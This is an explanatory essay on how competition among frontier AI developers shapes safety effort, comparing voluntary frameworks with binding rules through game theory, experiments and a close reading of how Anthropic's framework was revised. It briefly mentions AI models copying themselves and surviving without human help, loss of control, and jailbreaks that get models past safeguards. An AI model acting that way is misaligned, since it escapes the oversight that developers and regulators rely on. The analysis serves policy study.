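# Competition between AI developers, voluntary safety commitments and the case for binding rules

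## Voluntary commitments, binding rules and the claim under test

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The best known are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Other developers are a short way behind, and many of them are Chinese companies with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months.

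The heads of several of these companies have warned in public that their technology could cause catastrophes, and since 2023 the companies have published promises about how they will prevent them. The developers wrote most of these promises themselves and can rewrite them. One of the main disputes in AI policy is whether such promises can last among companies that compete this hard, or whether only law can hold all of them to one standard. By late 2026 some of the companies favored binding law. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, quotes what Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on 30 November: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." The Axios journalists added that no new laws had followed in the eleven weeks since his first essay on the subject.

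### What the developers compete for

Customers can switch quickly between developers. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (an S-1 is the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public), still considered the quarter weak, partly because users had disliked several of Anthropic's models while a new one from OpenAI impressed them. A slow quarter hurts because Anthropic's income depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Some of the cloud companies that supply its computing capacity also sell their own competing models.

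By thezvi's reading of Anthropic's IPO filing, the company had raised $141 billion and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Observers expected the stock market to value it at more than $1 trillion. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, CBS News quoted David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, as saying that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

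Developers also compete for staff. Pay packages for leading researchers keep growing, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), and a developer that loses its best people loses much of its knowledge.

Being first also matters because developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones, so a small lead today may grow. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to bring about this feedback loop. OpenAI has worried about such a race since at least 2018, when it published a Charter that warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Governments compete too. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) reported that the White House had endorsed the race because it did not want the United States to lose its edge over China.

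### Promises and safety frameworks

A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise that no law requires and that the company can change or drop. For example, on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with President Trump, and promised internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of the race between laboratories, points out that the document sets no penalties and does not address the speed of development.

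The most detailed voluntary commitments are safety frameworks, documents in which a developer states which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Suppose a company named Alder worries that a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Before every release, its staff ask the model a hundred laboratory questions. Sixty right answers is the capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Above sixty, Alder promises to keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on isolated machines to protect them from theft, and to run filters that block questions about viruses. It also makes a pause pledge, promising not to release this model or train a stronger one until both safeguards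 are in place.

Alder wrote all of this itself, and its directors can change it at their next meeting. They may already have included a competitor clause, which makes a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Alder's might let the pause lapse once another company has released an equally capable model without such filters. If Alder and its rivals instead jointly adopted and followed common rules, with or without government backing, they would have an industry agreement.

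### Three grades of legal duty

A mandate is a legal duty backed by a penalty or by a power to stop the activity. AI safety mandates differ mainly in how much they let the developer decide.

The lightest binding rule is a duty to disclose. Alder would have to tell the public, or an agency, which safety procedures it has, which tests it ran and what went wrong. It could be careless and still comply, as long as its reports were accurate. Even so, there is a reason to start with disclosure. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic backed transparency laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. A stricter law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers, whereas disclosure would give legislators evidence they could use to write a better law later.

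A publish-and-follow law goes further. It makes developers publish a safety framework and comply with it, but leaves the content largely to them. Alder would now break the law if it promised isolated machines and kept the weights on an ordinary server, but it could still set its threshold at eighty right answers instead of sixty. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, includes both this kind of duty and disclosure duties. The document with legal force may also differ from the one a company treats as its real policy. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, a choice thezvi complained about in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

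The most demanding binding rule is a burden-shifting mandate, under which a developer may not proceed until it has shown that the risk is acceptable. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes a version in which the regulator sets the acceptable level of risk and the developer must provide evidence that its activities stay below it. Alder would no longer be able to set its own standard or choose to ignore it.

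The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose Alder's new model answers fifty-five questions correctly, but two of the testers suspect that it could do better with more skilful prompting, and a third thinks the questions overlook an easier way to make a virus. Nobody has shown whether the model is safe or dangerous. Alder's framework allows the release because fifty-five is below the threshold of sixty. A burden-shifting mandate would delay the release until Alder had paid for further tests and persuaded the regulator, and Alder would bear the cost of the delay.

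Advocates of such a rule object to company frameworks on this ground. Frameworks that rely on tests for dangerous capabilities "reverse the burden of proof", according to *Taking control* (2023), because they let developers keep building more powerful models until a danger has appeared. Developers in other high-risk industries commonly carry that burden. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes it as normal practice there to demonstrate acceptable risk in a document called a safety case. This may be hard to do for AI. *Taking control* concedes that experts do not yet know how to show that an advanced system is safe.

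A government power to block a release is distinct from a burden on the developer, though the two often occur together. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model that it judged to present unacceptable risks. He compares this to aircraft regulation. But the outcome could depend on how the statute words the test. If an agency must first find the risk unacceptable, Alder's doubtful fifty-five might still be released, whereas if the model must first meet a safety standard, it might not.

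### The argument in five links

The case for binding rules, in the form in which many advocates put it, is a chain:

1. Care costs time.
2. A rival gains from the delay.
3. So each developer cuts care, even if all of them would prefer that none did.
4. A promise that its maker can revise does not change this.
5. Therefore only a uniform binding rule does.

Testing a model, securing it and fixing the problems that tests find all take people and computers that could be working on the next model. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model (the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It did so to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how far it does what its makers intend. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety work, and more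 than a hundred were to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on Amodei's proposals. The claim that care slows development holds as long as some worthwhile precautions take time, even if others don't.

The second link in the argument is that delay hurts Alder and helps a rival, here called Birch. If Alder waits six weeks and its customers, investors and engineers wait with it, the delay does Alder little harm. The argument requires that some of them leave for Birch, or that Birch use the six weeks to gain a lead that Alder cannot later make up.

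The third link in the argument is a collective-action problem, a situation in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each gains by not holding back. The result is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety effort because the others have, or may. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the usual account, in which one company trims its testing to release sooner, the others match it, and all end up with less safety than they wanted and roughly the same competitive positions. This can happen even if nobody is reckless or greedy, because it is enough that Alder's directors expect Birch to cut its own safety effort. Whether they would then cut theirs depends on the size of the prize and of the danger, which game theorists have tried to model.

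A promise does not help because the pressure that made Alder want to cut corners remains when keeping the promise starts to hurt Alder, and its directors can then amend it. Birch's directors know this, so even if Alder intends to keep its word, Birch cannot safely slow down in reliance on it. The promise therefore does not change what Birch does, which was the source of the pressure on Alder.

The conclusion calls for a rule that is both binding, so that Alder cannot rewrite it, and uniform, so that Birch gains nothing by staying outside it. Amodei wants a law for a similar reason. According to InfoCom, he thinks a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. Uniformity also raises the question of whether state or federal law should apply. Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws, would give American developers one rule but remove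 any stricter ones that states had passed. Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states may exceed.

The word "only" makes the conclusion a strong one. It rules out industry agreements, fear of lawsuits and the preferences of customers as substitutes.

### Who argues it and who disputes which link

The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group, called for binding law in its AI Safety Newsletter. *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* described company frameworks as unenforceable and warned that the profit motive can erode safety practices. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes a similar argument in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Researchers tend to support particular steps in the argument. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a voluntary pledge on speed achieves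 little unless it binds every laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who trailed their opponent were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Some developers have also called for rules. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Axios that there was "no path forward without regulation". OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits, with laboratories proving their safeguards before they cross each new threshold.

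Objections target different steps in the argument. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, asked Huamani and Chan to imagine an industry that measured success, as airlines do, by punctuality and the absence of crashes. In such an industry, a company would gain less from a rival's caution. Amodei wants a law and accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he describes an opposing "Race to the Top", in which recruits and customers reward a careful company and its rivals copy it.

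Some modellers also question the third link. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that in a middle range of danger, racing and holding back are both stable, so either could result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliable systems can change the result.

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford argues against the fourth link, holding that voluntary commitments are useful as an early stage of regulation: companies find out what is feasible, the practice spreads, and legislators make it compulsory if too few follow it, much as happened in aviation.

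Most of the disagreement is over the fifth. The Live Science opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* points to the nuclear operators who set up their own safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and suggests that AI companies could police one another the same way. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the White House commitment as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb its fixed costs and small ones cannot. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a state can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within its borders but hardly beyond them, and that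 the Trump administration already cites the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason against regulation.

Some critics think the proposed mandates are too weak. On the evening Amodei published his November essay, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said publicly that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

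## Why a careful developer may still cut safety when rivals do not

Suppose Alder and Birch each choose between a careful programme, with full testing and security, and a fast one that skips part of both. Neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own. The payoffs below are illustrative and stand for everything the directors care about, such as profit, reputation and survival. Alder's payoff comes first in each cell.

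| | Birch careful | Birch fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Alder fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Alder earns more by going fast, whatever Birch does. If Birch is careful, going fast earns Alder 4 instead of 3. If Birch is fast, going fast earns Alder 2 instead of 1. The same is true for Birch, so both companies go fast and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise does not change this, because even if Alder were certain that Birch would keep its word, Alder would still gain 1 by going fast.

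Now suppose that skipping tests could cause a catastrophe that would hurt the company responsible along with everyone else. A developer that goes fast alone then has an expected payoff of only 2.5. For simplicity, the other payoffs stay the same.

| | Birch careful | Birch fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **Alder fast** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Alder now does best by matching Birch. Care gives it 3 rather than 2.5 if Birch is careful, and speed gives it 2 rather than 1 if Birch goes fast. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, both careful and both fast, in which neither company gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A promise to be careful can be enough here if the other side believes it. If Alder thinks there is a probability p that Birch will be careful, care is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) to Alder and speed is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so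 care is worth more once p exceeds two thirds. If Alder is only 60% confident that Birch will be careful, it will go fast, even though it would prefer both to be careful.

A large enough legal penalty works in the prisoner's dilemma, where a promise fails. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine. If it is above 1, care is the better choice for Alder whether Birch is careful or fast. A fine of 5 is enough if the regulator catches one offender in four, for an expected penalty of 1.25, but not if it catches one in ten. In the stag hunt, even a weak penalty helps. An expected penalty of 0.5 lowers how confident Alder must be that Birch will be careful from two thirds to one third. The arithmetic is the same if an industry body imposes the penalty. A rival that the rule doesn't cover keeps its old payoffs.

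### Hockey helmets

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard illustration in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). It starts from a *Newsweek* report on Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, who had suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. Players thought helmets made sense, but some believed helmets would slow them down, and others feared ridicule. One player admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but said he did not "because the other guys don't". If the league required helmets, he added, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots.

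A rule can also change what a precaution signals. Schelling points out that wearing a helmet may look cowardly when it is voluntary, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, if Alder alone delays a release, investors may conclude that its model is not good enough, but they may have less reason to think so if the law requires the same delay of every developer.

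Schelling also extends the prisoner's dilemma to many players, and asks how large a group must be before its members gain from restraint even if nobody else joins them. A lighthouse needs only enough shipowners to spread the cost, and they still benefit if others use the light without paying. Restraint in whaling is harder, since a few crews that limit their catch gain nothing if enough others hunt without limit. Some AI precautions are like the lighthouse. For example, three developers could share the cost of research on safeguards and all benefit, no matter who else used the results. Holding back a dangerous capability looks more like whaling, especially if a single developer that refused to do so could cause the disaster.

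Schelling separates problems by the kind of solution they need. In some, such as the stag hunt, the better outcome sustains itself once everyone confidently expects it. Others, including the prisoner's dilemma, need coercion, an enforceable contract or some way to make each player's choice depend on everyone else's.

### A race to build the first powerful AI

Alder and Birch had only two levels of care to choose from, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI in which each team chooses how much safety to give up. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works properly equals the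 winner's safety level, whatever precautions the losers took, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The teams do not mind who wins if e is 0, but they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

If a team does not know anyone's capability, not even its own, lowering its safety level s by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also slightly raises the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n with n teams. The benefit and the added risk balance at s = μ/(e × n), or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the chance that the race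 ends in disaster, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 1.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity always raises the danger, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ, the relative importance of capability, at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five.

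The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When all capabilities are public, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level below the leader's by more than the gap between them, and at some point this is riskier than letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to the gap divided by the enmity between the teams. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, that level is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance that the leader's AI causes a disaster. If nobody knows how close the race is, teams can't fine-tune their risk-taking to the gap.

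Armstrong and colleagues' model does not show that developers should keep secrets, because its teams choose once and never react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that push a dangerous technology forward until each decides to stop for good. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, there is a limit beyond which neither continues, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If the news travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. These firms learn about each other's conduct, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn about each other's capability. Alder could therefore make a race more dangerous by revealing that Birch is right behind it, and less dangerous by proving that it has paused.

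### What makes cooperation pay

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out when care is the rational choice for a company that is unsure about its rival. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Let a be the company's payoff when both are careful, b when it is careful alone, c when it is fast alone and d when both are fast. If p is the probability that the rival will be careful, care is rational when

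p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

They draw five conditions for cooperation from this formula:

- high trust (a higher p)
- a large shared gain from mutual care (a higher a)
- low exposure, meaning that a company loses little by being careful alone (a higher b)
- low advantage from being fast alone (a lower c)
- a large shared loss when both are fast (a lower d)

Some of the conditions work better alone than others. In the prisoner's dilemma between Alder and Birch, trust alone does not help, because going fast yields exactly 1 more than being careful at any p. The game becomes a stag hunt if the payoff from mutual care rises above 4, or if the payoff from being fast alone falls below 3. Lowering d, as a more frightening catastrophe would, does not by itself make both companies careful. If both expect only 0.5 when both go fast, Alder prefers to be careful against a fast Birch,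 because 1 is more than 0.5, but still goes fast against a careful Birch. The stable result is one careful company and one fast one, and each would like the other to be the careful one. Askell and colleagues note that more trust weakens the incentive to cooperate in games of this kind.

Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which like AI developers gain from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and market forces make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. They expect these forces to be weaker for AI. Customers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a company cannot pay for damage greater than its assets. Two developers also have more to gain from cutting safety when neither is far ahead.

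Cooperation is also usually easier among companies that deal with each other repeatedly, because they can reward care and punish carelessness. If AI progress were to leap forward suddenly, the race would be closer to a single encounter, and much of that advantage would disappear.

They assume that being first is at least moderately valuable, but concede that this may be wrong, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and often do better. If Birch could easily catch up after Alder's release, neither company would have much reason to skip tests.

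### What people do in an experimental race

*To regulate or not* (2019) describes an idealised AI race in which participants who ignore safety save money and move faster, but bear the extra risk themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a similar race with 471 people recruited online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

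Each participant ran a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round, after seeing the opponent's earlier choices. Safe moved the company one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Safe earned 1 point against a Safe opponent and 0.6 against an Unsafe one, while Unsafe earned 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize.

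Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback, in which a winning or tied company lost everything it had earned. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player's risk was this maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. In the 60% group, someone who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of losing everything after a win.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Participants in the 90% group did not play more safely than those in the 60% group, and a separate test of willingness to take risks did not predict participants' choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed significantly from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. A figure caption reports less Unsafe play in the 10% group, while the regression signs and the rest of the text indicate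 more.

The findings that support the race argument come from exploratory analysis. In the simplest regression that includes the previous round, participants had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. But in the type of model the researchers had preregistered, which allows some pairs to be generally more reckless than others, the effect was much smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

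The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full models (p = 0.048). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates in the same model were reversed, with the leader more likely to choose Unsafe again.

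This experiment is also imperfect evidence for a collective-action problem. Even before the prize, two Unsafe players earned 2 points each per round and two Safe players only 1, so the players, unlike Alder and Birch, were not better off when both were cautious. Everyone also played against a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the fact that Unsafe earned more points. It does suggest that people respond to what a rival has just done.

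### Evidence from rival scientists

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. They compete for credit, which goes mainly to the first team to publish. The archive records objective measures of each structure's quality, so economists can compare quality across projects with more and less competition.

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models a scientist who must decide how long to let a project mature. More time improves the work but gives a rival the chance to publish first. Projects with the highest potential attract the most competitors, so Hill and Stein predict that they will also be the most rushed. Data on protein structures fit this prediction: structures with higher potential attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard. Hill and Stein estimate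 that improving these low-quality structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion for the period since the Protein Data Bank opened in 1971.

Hill and Stein test whether the poorer quality could arise because important proteins are harder to work out. They look at scientists whose jobs make publishing and being first less important to them. The link between a protein's potential, speed and poor quality is weaker among these scientists, but it should be about as strong if difficulty were the whole explanation.

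*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) finds that winners of races in structural biology get more attention but do not take everything, and that losing teams are only 2.6% less likely to publish. So competition seems to have lowered quality even where coming second still brought rewards. This is the best evidence here that real rivals take less care to save time, but it does not settle how far the effect carries over to AI. A rushed protein structure is a worse scientific product, whereas a rushed AI model could endanger people outside the race. A company that fears lawsuits or a scandal also has reasons for care that a laboratory may lack.

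### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many arguments for racing assume that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the payoffs behind this view and rejects it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The paper argues that people who favour racing overestimate what they would gain, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that lets readers enter their own probability of doom, disputes the popular argument that if one side does not build the technology, the other will.

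A high enough probability of catastrophe turns the prisoner's dilemma between Alder and Birch into a stag hunt. Suppose that whenever at least one of them goes fast, there is a probability q of a catastrophe that reduces both payoffs to zero. Going fast alone is then worth 4 × (1 − q). Once q is above 25%, this is less than the 3 that each company gets when both are careful, so neither gains by going fast alone. Below 25% the game remains a prisoner's dilemma, even though both companies would suffer the catastrophe.

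Racing remains a stable outcome for any q below 100%, because Alder can no longer prevent the danger once Birch has gone fast. Alder's expected payoff is then 1 × (1 − q) if it is careful and 2 × (1 − q) if it goes fast. But if each fast company adds its own independent risk of catastrophe, Alder's caution removes part of the danger, and with q above 50% Alder does better by being careful even against a fast Birch. Alder's best choice therefore depends partly on the technical question of whether the risk comes from the most advanced model in the world or adds up across developers.

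*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can change speed at any time. The danger depends on how far the most capable model is ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady pace. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, only holding back, or pacing, is stable. In between, either is possible. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour pacing. A delay before rivals learn about a firm's internal models makes pacing harder, because the firm can build a larger lead before anyone reacts.

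Suppose that profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race, and that safety research advances at half the speed of a racing firm. By the paper's formulas, both firms then do better by pacing together once racing is as dangerous as a constant 10% risk of disaster a year. Even then, each may be tempted to race alone, because its own profits grow faster while its rival stands still.

In this model, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would race in fewer cases. A race can therefore be intolerable for the public at a much lower level of risk than the one that makes it a prisoner's dilemma for shareholders.

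*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to favour speed over safety, which raises the risk. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to lose from achieving AGI.

Developers may also prefer that everyone be fast rather than careful, for example because they think the danger is small or expect other people to bear most of it. They would then have no collective-action problem and would gain little from an industry agreement, so the case for a mandate would rest on the harm to the public. Advocates who describe developers as trapped against their will should therefore show that developers would rather everyone be careful.

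To find out which game the developers are playing, someone would have to measure how many customers, investors and engineers a developer loses when it delays alone, how many it wins back later, and what a rival gains during the delay. Hill and Stein could estimate how much scientists lose by coming second because a public archive recorded thousands of races among them. But there are few frontier developers, and much of the relevant information is in their private accounts. The risk of catastrophe and the share of the loss that a company would expect to bear itself are even harder to estimate.

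Developers' beliefs about each other matter just as much. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to firms that suspect a rival might keep racing no matter what. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can make things worse, because each firm may prefer to wait for the other to stop first.

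Statements by developers give a little evidence about which game they are in. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, faced the question of whether he would support pausing as long as all his rivals did the same. He answered, "I think so." Taken literally, this is what a player in a stag hunt would say, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma gains most by racing when the others have stopped. Amodei said he would prefer a joint pause, which fits both games, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. How a developer behaves after a rival has visibly slowed down would be better evidence than either answer.

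## How developers' safety frameworks work and how they were loosened in 2024 and 2025

A promise to be careful helps in a stag hunt only if the rival believes it, and a rival has less reason to believe a promise that leaves its maker many ways out. Anthropic publishes each version of its framework with a list of changes, so readers can see where those ways out are. Version 2.2, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), applied from 14 May 2025 until a rewrite in February 2026 dropped the pause pledge.

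### From threshold to amendment

Version 2.2 has four capability thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and two for the automation of AI research. The lower weapons threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic measures this help against what the same people could do with funding, up to a year and the online resources available in 2023. It says it is uncertain exactly where to draw the line. It keeps a list of specific capabilities of concern but treats the list as sensitive, so the public cannot check it. There is no threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic promises to keep studying.

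Testing begins with a quick check of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through full tests. A model qualifies if it has four times the effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements, for example in fine-tuning and prompting. Effective compute combines raw computing power with gains from better algorithms. A model that meets neither condition needs no further tests unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, orders them.

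In the full tests, staff map how an attacker could use the model, try to get dangerous help from a version without safety training, and forecast how much better the model might soon do. The tests have no pass mark, so staff must make a case that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. If they cannot, Anthropic treats the model as though it had crossed it. This partly answers the objection that company frameworks reverse the burden of proof. Under such a rule, Alder could not release its model on a score of fifty-five alone. Its staff would also have to answer the two testers who suspected that the model could do better, though Alder's own chief executive would decide whether they had.

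A model that crosses the lower weapons threshold needs protections that Anthropic calls the ASL-3 Standard (for AI Safety Level 3). Expert testers who attack the system must show that real attackers would be highly unlikely to get dangerous help from it consistently. Again there is no fixed failure rate, because Anthropic says a sensible one would depend on other defences, such as how fast it can respond to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Security must also protect the model's weights against most thieves, including criminal groups and corporate spies. Anthropic expected this security work to occupy 5–10% of its employees.

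Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence is good enough. They must inform the board of directors and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before they go ahead, but neither has to agree. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

If the safeguards are not ready, the same two people may approve interim measures that give equal assurance but can be put in place faster, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those fail too, Anthropic promises to withdraw the model or delete its weights. It also promises not to train an equally capable model until the security standard is in place. This promise covers only security, so missing filters against misuse would not stop training. Anthropic expected to need the harsher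 measures rarely.

The chief executive and the officer also propose amendments, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Anthropic publishes the new text before it takes effect, but there is no minimum notice period and no limit on what an amendment may change. Where the wording is unintentionally ambiguous, the officer or the chief executive decides what it means.

OpenAI's leaders have at least as much discretion. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and may reject its advice or decide without it. The board can reverse their decisions.

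### Anthropic's three revisions

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the changes in each version. The October 2024 revision made the policy stricter in some ways. Anthropic added a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research and began to require written reports on capabilities and safeguards, with comments from internal critics and outside experts.

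Other changes in October 2024 loosened it:

- In the first version, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help triggered stronger safeguards. This became a "checkpoint" that triggers only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had chosen the original threshold as a stopgap, and now believed that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3.
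- The interval between full tests rose from three months to six. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had forced teams to test often rather than well.
- Two fixed numbers disappeared. Anthropic had promised to spend 1% of compute on drawing out a model's abilities, and to keep a sixfold buffer between its models and the danger level. It explained that specific methods go out of date, and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer.
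- Models below the thresholds lost a promised protection against distillation, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. Anthropic reasoned that these models were not yet capable enough to be dangerous.

One change is harder to classify. The first version relied on tests that Anthropic had specified in advance, while the second relied on an argument that the model is far enough from the threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. A good argument can include more evidence than a fixed test, but a company can't reinterpret a fixed test after seeing the result.

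In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher weapons threshold, for models that would substantially help a state's weapons programme, and split its threshold for AI research into two. These changes clarified and partly tightened the policy. Anthropic also loosened the policy by dropping a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it had built models of the level below because, it said, dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

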